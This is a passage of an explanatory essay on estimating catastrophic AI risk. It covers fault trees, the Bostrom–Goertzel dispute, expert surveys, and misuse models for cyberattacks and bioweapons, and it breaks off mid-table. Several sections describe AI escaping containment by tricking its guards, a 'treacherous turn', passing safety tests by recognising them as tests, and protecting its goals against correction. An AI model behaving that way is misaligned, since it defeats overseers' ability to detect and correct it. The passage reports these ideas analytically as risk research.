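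Despite these criticisms, the reviewers wanted the commission to use fault trees more widely. They thought the study was best at describing how accidents could unfold and which were relatively likely. Where data were inadequate, they recommended still mapping the possible accidents and stating the limits of knowledge, without pressure to quantify everything. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, still doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the short operating record already implied.

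Even a more favourable assessment found the study overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

The study's ranking of dangers held up better than its precision. It found that small leaks, human errors and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down contributed heavily to the risk, and the Lewis group complained that the commission was paying too little attention to them. Six months later, in March 1979, all three contributed to the partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

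### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016) applied fault trees to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by a superintelligent AI that has seized control from humanity. They leave "major" undefined, except that losing control does not count as a catastrophe in itself.

The superintelligence in their model begins as a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, or build a better successor, until it far exceeds human abilities, a process they call takeoff. The top event has two branches joined by an AND gate: the AI gains enough power to dominate the world, and it uses that power unsafely. Each branch requires three conditions.

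The AI gains decisive power if:

- superintelligence from takeoff is possible
- people create a seed AI
- containment fails

Its actions are unsafe if:

- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
- it does not make its own goals safe
- nobody deters it from acting on unsafe goals

All six conditions have to hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. In the small tree's terms, they form a single minimal cut set at this level of detail.

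Most of the alternatives appear further down the tree. People could create a seed AI by designing something new or by emulating a whole human brain. The new design might have general human-level intelligence, copy the brain only in part, or be mediocre at most things but excellent at AI research. To emulate a brain, engineers would have to scan it in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model and run the simulation. An AND gate joins these steps because all three are required.

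Containment can fail at two stages. First, limits on takeoff might not work, whether takeoff is too fast for people to intervene or slow enough to give them a chance. Second, once the AI is superintelligent, its developers might have no containment in place, or the AI might escape, perhaps by tricking its guards. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either stage fails, but then explain that the AI gains decisive power if it takes off and is not contained, which requires both stages to fail. If each stage had an independent 50% chance of failing, the first reading (an OR gate) would give a 75% chance of failure and the second (an AND gate) would give 25%.

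The tree also breaks down how human attempts to make the AI's goals safe could fail. It divides these attempts into three types: those that rely on mathematical proof before launch, those that train the AI during takeoff, and all others. Each type could fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, someone makes a mistake such as a coding error, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure could occur before or during takeoff, which gives 30 basic events.

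Barrett and Baum were unsure how some safety measures combine, so they marked two gates "AND/OR?". One combines the failures of four kinds of measure built in before takeoff, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. It is an AND gate if any one measure is enough, because all four would have to fail, and an OR gate if the AI needs all four, because one failure would be enough. If each measure had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 0.16% with an AND gate and 59% with an OR gate.

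Possible interventions appear in the tree as separate boxes with arrows to the events they could affect, as in influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added boxes for decisions. Boards that review risky research could stop a seed AI project or require containment. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff but would be useless in a fast one. Funding for safety research has an arrow to each of the 30 failures, because it might help a lot with some and very little with others.

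Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, so their tree cannot be used to determine which intervention would work best. It also covers little besides misalignment. It has no branch for a terrorist using an obedient AI to make a virus, for example, so a tree for all AI catastrophes would need more branches.

### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the same tree to analyse a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who had both written about superintelligence for years. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Goertzel, an AI researcher, had published detailed criticisms of the book. Baum and colleagues matched three of their disagreements to three of the six conditions.

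Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time to contain it. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought that an AI of less than human intelligence would find it too hard to maintain a web of lies, so people would probably catch it and reprogram it or shut it down. Baum and colleagues call this possibility the "sordid stumble".

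Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argued that simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, are easier to build in than anything resembling human values. Goertzel replied that AI systems were getting better at learning complicated things, and that human values might be only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts.

Finally, they disagreed about whether an AI with bad values would improve them. Bostrom expected it to protect its existing goals, since a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on universal values, though he acknowledged that people might find some versions of these abhorrent.

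Baum and colleagues translated these arguments into probabilities, which are their own readings rather than figures Bostrom or Goertzel gave. The last column shows the weight Baum's team gave Bostrom's position, with the rest going to Goertzel's.

| Condition | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% |
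| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | **51%** | **10%** | |

They set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience, so each total is the product of the three numbers in its column. The total is 25% with their own weights and 26% with equal weights, even though equal weights give much more credence to the treacherous turn and much less to the idea that an AI would protect its goals.

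Both weighted totals come from averaging each condition separately and then multiplying the averages. This treats the three disputes as unrelated, so that Bostrom could be right about one and Goertzel about another. If one of them had to be right about all three, and was equally likely to be either, the total would be the average of 51% and 10%, or about 31%.

On the table's figures, the difficulty of teaching an AI human values is the largest crux, meaning the question whose answer would do most to close the fivefold gap. If Bostrom accepted Goertzel's figure for human attempts to make the goals safe, his total would fall from 51% to 23%. If he instead accepted Goertzel's figure for containment, it would fall only to 43%. But Baum and colleagues let the treacherous turn change the containment figure by only 10 points, reasoning that containment also depends on other things. Giving the treacherous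 turn more influence could change the ranking.

Baum and colleagues had low confidence in all the numbers and thought the 25% was probably too high. In particular, they doubted that someone would certainly create a seed AI. If the chance of that were 10%, the totals for Bostrom and Goertzel would fall to about 5% and 1%, but they would still differ by a factor of five. The comparison is therefore more robust than the totals, as long as the two men agree about the conditions that Baum and colleagues set to 100%.

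The model also helps explain a practical disagreement. Bostrom favoured building superintelligence in a single international project whose scientists would be almost completely cut off from the outside world. Goertzel thought an open project would be safer, because an AI in contact with many people would be less likely to develop in undesirable ways. Baum and colleagues point out that strict confinement could make containment more likely to succeed but also make it harder for the AI to learn human values.

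Whether these effects raise or lower the total depends on the starting values. Suppose strict confinement cut the chance of containment failing by a sixth but added 10 percentage points to the chance of unsafe goals. Those 10 points would raise Goertzel's 40% by a quarter and Bostrom's 90% by a ninth. Confinement would then raise Goertzel's total by about 4% of its value and lower Bostrom's by about 7%. Goertzel and Bostrom could therefore disagree about whether to use confinement even if they agreed completely about its effects.

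### Where fault trees strain on AI

No fault tree can be complete, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledged even for reactors. An analyst can only give good reasons to think the omissions are small. This is harder for AI because there are few past failures to learn from, and people are bad at spotting gaps. In an experiment with a fault tree for a car that would not start, participants largely failed to notice that whole branches were missing.

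Leaving out a branch beneath an OR gate makes the total probability too low, because a route to catastrophe is missing. The total is too high if the tree leaves out a condition beneath an AND gate, because the catastrophe requires that condition too. Barrett and Baum added boxes for "other" designs and failures, which show where the tree is incomplete, but anyone calculating a total would have to guess the probabilities for those boxes.

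Feedback loops are also hard to represent. If one company shortens its safety tests, its rivals may shorten theirs, which gives the first company a reason to cut further. Neither a fault tree nor an ordinary Bayesian network allows an event to be among its own causes. An analyst can draw a copy of the network for each month or year, but then needs many more estimates. Structural risk consists largely of such loops, so a tree will usually represent it less well than misuse. Someone who worries mainly about structural risk may therefore find the tree's total too low.

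Adversaries are hard to model in a fault tree because they react to defences. Suppose a terrorist group could use either of two AI systems in an attack, and better safeguards make one of them useless to the group. A tree with fixed probabilities would show a large drop in risk, even though the group could switch to the other system.

A misaligned AI could behave like an adversary too. If three independent tests each miss 10% of misaligned systems, only 0.1% of those systems will pass all three. But if systems pass one test because they recognize it as a test, they may pass the others as well, and the true figure could be close to 10%. As in the control rod problem, the failures would share a common cause, in this case the AI's ability to deceive.

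An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that a modern neural network does not divide up in this way, and that its behaviour can change when developers retrain it. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while it is running.

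Their solution keeps the general approach of probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition that grew out of the reactor study, but changes three parts of it. To find possible dangers, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what it has the means to do, and the areas of society it could affect. This replaces the list of components and is meant to stop assessors from considering only the most familiar threats. It cannot guarantee that they find every danger, but it makes them look in places they might otherwise have missed.

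Assessors then trace possible routes to harm forward from the system's features and backward from the harm, much as event trees and fault trees do. They also trace how damage might grow as it spreads through society. For example, to assess whether an AI could gain access to sensitive information, they might use theory to identify possible attacks and tests to find out which work.

The third change is that assessors express uncertainty by placing each risk in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, each typically spanning a factor of ten. They also write down their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities would be unjustified for events with little or no historical record. The Lewis group had similarly advised using a range rather than a single number for the control rods.

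Bands this wide would hide some disagreements. The totals for Bostrom and Goertzel, 51% and 10%, would both fall in a band from 10% to 100%. But Expert A's 17% for misalignment and Expert B's 1% would fall in different bands, so their disagreement would still be visible. The written assumptions could then help them see why they disagree, if each had filled in the assessment separately.

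## Surveys that ask about each pathway separately

Baum and colleagues inferred Bostrom's and Goertzel's probabilities from their writings. Other researchers have asked experts for such probabilities directly, surveying enough of them to see how much individuals differ.

### Dividing up an assumed catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the one that occurred. The survey went out in August 2020 to 135 people, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 replied.

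| Scenario | What happens | Nearest pathway |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, end human control once they are capable enough | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity loses some of its influence for good | Misalignment |
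| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Structural risk |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Misuse |

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for every scenario in the table. The median was 20% for "other scenarios", a category for accidents and anything else. Most of the scenarios respondents described in that category had never been published.

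Few respondents thought every scenario was about equally likely, even though these medians are similar. Almost all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

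The medians can't be used as a breakdown of the risk because they add up to at most 82.5%, even though the scenarios and "something else" together cover every possibility. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, but the separate medians for those scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. Adding the medians would therefore understate the group's concern about misalignment by at least a quarter.

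Because the question assumes a catastrophe, the answers have to be multiplied by a total before they become probabilities for a pathway:

P(misuse causes a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(misuse was the cause | catastrophe)

The same respondents' estimates of the total had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Someone who puts the total at 10% and attributes 12.5% of it to misuse gives a misuse catastrophe a probability of 1.25%. With a total of 80% and the same split, the probability would be 10%.

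The question is also about the actual cause of the catastrophe, so the answers depend on which danger respondents expect to happen first. Of the respondents, 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these people may find the scenario as plausible as before but now think something else is more likely to happen first.

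The survey broadly defined a catastrophe "due to AI" as any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI could have prevented, had someone built it. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so.

Another reader used the results to calculate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this. The respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no field of research corresponds to a single scenario. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and misalignment less likely.

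### A part that is larger than the whole

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other research and grant-making organizations. He received 44 replies.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first as a result of humanity doing too little technical safety research, and then as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended behaviour, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

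Unintended behaviour is close to misalignment, while too little research is the lack of a remedy. Respondents' comments show that they connected the two in different ways. One gave 20% for too little research and 90% for unintended behaviour because they considered research necessary but far from sufficient. Others thought that researchers might solve the technical problems but companies might ignore the solution. A few gave the higher figure to too little research. One of them, who answered 10% for too little research and 5% for unintended behaviour, reasoned that a massive research effort might also prevent coordination failures, such as a nuclear war.

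One person answered about 2% to both questions, while another answered 98% and 96%. The average answer for unintended behaviour was 80% among respondents from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI.

Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% for unintended behaviour alone, three times the 10% that Clarke's respondents had given nine months earlier for an AI catastrophe of any kind. The figures would be inconsistent if they described the same loss, because one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. But the samples were different. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Clarke's.

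The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let people type any number, while Clarke's team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. "Drastically less" valuable may also have sounded milder than "existential catastrophe". Bensinger thought losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify, though others in the field reserve the term for losing most of it. A pathway estimate from one survey is therefore hard to compare with a total from another, even when many respondents work at the same places.

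### Twenty-four risks over five years

The largest survey to ask about separate risks is reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The panel was much broader than the AI safety community. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it included risk managers at large companies and policymakers from national governments.

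The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and for one in which governments and organizations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

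| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, so they are a poor guide to how much individual experts disagreed. Misalignment is missing from the table because its expected severity across all five levels of harm was lower. But the panel put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual, higher than for false information, and at 9% with pragmatic measures.

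Pragmatic measures cut the figure for competitive dynamics by more than half but the figure for power centralization by only about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues caution that they described the measures only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The gap therefore may not mean that races between developers are easier to stop than monopolies.

Some of the 24 risks fit well into one of the four pathways. Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, for instance, and competitive dynamics are a structural risk. But dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest figure, could belong to three of the four. The description that experts read covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, which might cause mass harm through "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". Two experts could both give this risk 21.5%, one because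 of terrorists and the other because of AI systems that deceive their developers.

The definition of a catastrophe covered even more varied outcomes, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state and the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible, so a disaster that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody counted as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same threshold, and that the thresholds may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

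The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. Saeri's team raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a summer 2026 survey, expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progressed slowly. If losses rose steadily, the total from the start of 2026 would pass $100 billion in 2029, though some of those crimes would not involve AI. An expert who added up losses this way could predict a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

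### Why the 24 risks don't add up to a total

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If 18 independent risks had a chance of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

Saeri and colleagues reject this inference. They did not ask for the probability that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

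The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A calculation that treats these as independent would count the same attack twice. The 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, so some of the catastrophes must be able to happen together. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. The 85% is therefore only one of many totals consistent with the panel's answers.

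### Smaller disasters, different causes

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

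Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most of these are accidents or misuse, and none requires an AI system with goals of its own. Clarke's median respondent, by contrast, attributed half of the probability of an existential catastrophe to misalignment.

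The contrast may partly reflect differences between the two groups of respondents. But there is also good reason to expect the mix of pathways to change with the size of the disaster. A faulty control system could easily cause a crash that kills 50 people, but could hardly kill everyone without something else going badly wrong. An AI system that wanted to disempower humanity would have a reason to continue after causing a smaller disaster. This matters for the Delphi study because its catastrophes range from a $100 billion loss to human extinction, and an expert's main worry could differ greatly between the two ends of that range.

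The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave AI a 1% chance of causing one by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08% and 2%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone is far higher than the 1% by 2030, but its threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion, whereas 10% of humanity is about 800 million people.

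The institute published no breakdown by pathway for this larger catastrophe, but it did compare AI with all other causes. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total catastrophic risk to AI in a world of rapid progress, and about 30% in a world of slow progress. Some forecasters gave AI a large share because they thought it was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could barely imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated most other dangers as separate from AI. If someone used AI to help engineer a pandemic that killed a billion people, the two groups might well disagree about whether AI had caused it.

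### Asking for priorities instead of probabilities

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who consented to publication. The median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

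The question did not mention AI, so the 25% covers every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent who thought extinction would be hard to cause assigned most of their probability to the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One would not apply the term to a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of disempowerment much higher, but thought disempowerment might not be bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives now.

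Survey respondents rated whether people working on existential risks should put more or less effort into each pathway, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They were not asked for a probability for each one. AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent dictatorship, had the strongest support, with an average of +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

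The average of −0.14 is close to zero because respondents with shorter and longer timelines had opposite preferences. The organizers asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median answer was 2033. Respondents who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned clearly towards fewer.

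These answers cannot be converted into probabilities, because respondents also considered how much others were already doing. One respondent gave AI-enabled bioterrorism a lower priority than authoritarian rule because national security agencies were likely to deal with it in the near term. Another thought all the issues deserved much more support and answered mainly by how neglected each was. Someone could believe that misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still want the next dollar to go to preventing a human takeover.

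Critics objected to who was invited. One said the result arose partly because the organizers had invited people from a like-minded circle and recommended memos to them, including some about human takeover, before asking for their priorities. This critic guessed that the circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another listed five groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. The organizer thought that many people had answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the event had selected for a particular set of views.

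The wording may also explain why misaligned AI scored below zero. Some respondents probably assumed a fixed budget. Those who didn't could ask for more of everything, but those who did had to cut another cause if they wanted more for human takeover. Misaligned AI was an obvious candidate because it already received so much attention.

Priorities are very different outside the safety community. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked AI researchers what worried them most. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were among the most common answers. Only 3% chose out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. But a researcher who answered "jobs" because unemployment seems much more likely than extinction could still agree with Clarke's respondents about what would probably cause extinction.

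### Similar averages, different people

When the surveys compare pathways, the averages tend to be close together. Clarke's five medians differ by no more than 2.5 percentage points. In the Delphi study, the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each Delphi expert also listed the three risks that concerned them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27% of the lists. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been on about 12.5% of the lists.

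Clarke and colleagues provide a way to tell whether averages like these come from shared uncertainty or from strong, opposing opinions. For each scenario, they calculated the average distance between respondents' answers and the mean. This distance would be zero if everyone had given the same answer, and about 28 percentage points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, so respondents disagreed substantially but were far from completely polarized. This fits respondents' low confidence in their own answers.

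The respondents did not divide neatly into schools of thought. Their estimates for different scenarios were only weakly correlated, so one estimate was little help in predicting the others. However, Clarke's team asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have hidden stronger patterns.

The Delphi experts differed most on the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization. On misalignment, some thought that researchers had already demonstrated deceptive behaviour in AI systems, while one doubted that any existing system could form its own goals. The experts still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's arguments, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such differences.

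Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than AI researchers' estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment that came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked the models to choose the primary cause from the four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers, the AI race 10%, organizational failures 1% and malicious use almost none.

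Kauk does not treat this as independent evidence about the risk. The models probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Someone who asks several chatbots could get the same answer each time and mistake it for confirmation.

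Asking for a primary cause also exaggerates agreement, among people as well as models. Suppose half of a group assigned 90% of the risk to misalignment, while the other half assigned it 30% and split the rest almost evenly among misuse, accidents and structural risk. Everyone would name misalignment as the primary cause, even though half of them thought a catastrophe would probably be caused by something else.

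## Estimates for misuse built from measurable parts

Misuse is easier to study with data than misalignment, because people already commit cybercrimes, and police forces, insurers and security companies record some of the results. Researchers can therefore estimate part of the risk from past cases and ask experts only what AI would change. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risks, set out six steps for doing this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

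### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray's team first chooses scenarios, each defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. For cybercrime, standard lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, and the team kept nine. These nine range from hobbyists who send fraudulent emails to elite state hackers who spy on other countries.

The second step splits each scenario into factors:

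Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is also a product, because every stage of an attack has to work. Experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one has.

Third, the team estimates every factor for a world in which attackers get no help from AI. This baseline comes mostly from crime statistics and past cases, and an outside expert reviews it. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

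The fourth step is to find a measure of what AI systems can do. Murray's team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for attackers who have an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers, as in the Delphi study of 24 risks.

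The last step combines the answers by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Since each run uses a single expert's answers, the spread of the results includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Multiplying the best guesses would usually give too low a result, because the uncertainty extends further above them than below. For example, if an expert thinks there are most likely 100 criminal groups of some kind, but that there could be as few as 50 or as many as 500, the distribution that the team fits to these answers has an average of (50 + 4 × 100 + 500) / 6, or about 158.

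Splitting the risk into measurable parts can reveal disagreements within a single pathway. In an invented example, two experts both expect AI to double the damage from one type of attack.

| | Without AI | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
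| **Expected annual damage** | **$10 million** | **$20 million** | **$20 million** |

The first expert might want AI companies to check who their customers are, so that fewer new groups can start. The second would probably rather help potential victims improve their defences.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all nine scenarios. It compared the baseline with the best AI systems of late 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. AI has since advanced so much that the hypothetical system may be closer to what attackers can use today.

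The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. The hypothetical system raised it considerably further. No single factor explained the increases. In one scenario, where criminals steal data and demand money for it, AI greatly increased the number of attacks but did not improve their chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario.

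Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. In the ransomware scenario, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the chance of success rose but the estimated ransom payments fell.

These two results may reflect the estimators more than AI. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to give up to 50 estimates, and the exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its output included the argument that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which cut off the high values that pull up an average.

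In the one scenario that both the humans and the model assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The finding that different factors drive different scenarios therefore rests mainly on one language model's judgment, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

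The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no limit. Still, the team can use the disagreement to decide where to look for better evidence. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing such numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

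SaferAI had said that experts find it easier to agree on narrow questions. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong post about the project, replied that if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the organizers hide that dispute by choosing the model. SaferAI answered that experts who give different totals may simply have imagined different attacks, which narrow questions help to prevent. Both could be right. Asking the same experts for the parts and the total would help to show which problem is bigger, and SaferAI said it would like to do this but had lacked the time and money.

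### The risk of an epidemic

Past cases are much rarer for biological risks, so researchers have relied more on conditional forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants also estimated how this chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies then added safeguards. The table gives the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

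| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI systems into giving forbidden help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI added.

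Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. Someone who gives a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI passes the test can't consistently give more than a 20% chance of its passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. But when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had matched the top team by April 2025.

A forecaster who still trusted their conditional estimate should then have raised their overall figure from 0.3% to 1.5%. But they could instead have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought, and so a weaker sign of danger.

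### A laboratory test of one part

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, tested more directly whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt several standard tasks. It compared how many completed all three core tasks using only the internet with how many did so when they could also use language models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 forecasters predict the results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

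| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and language models |
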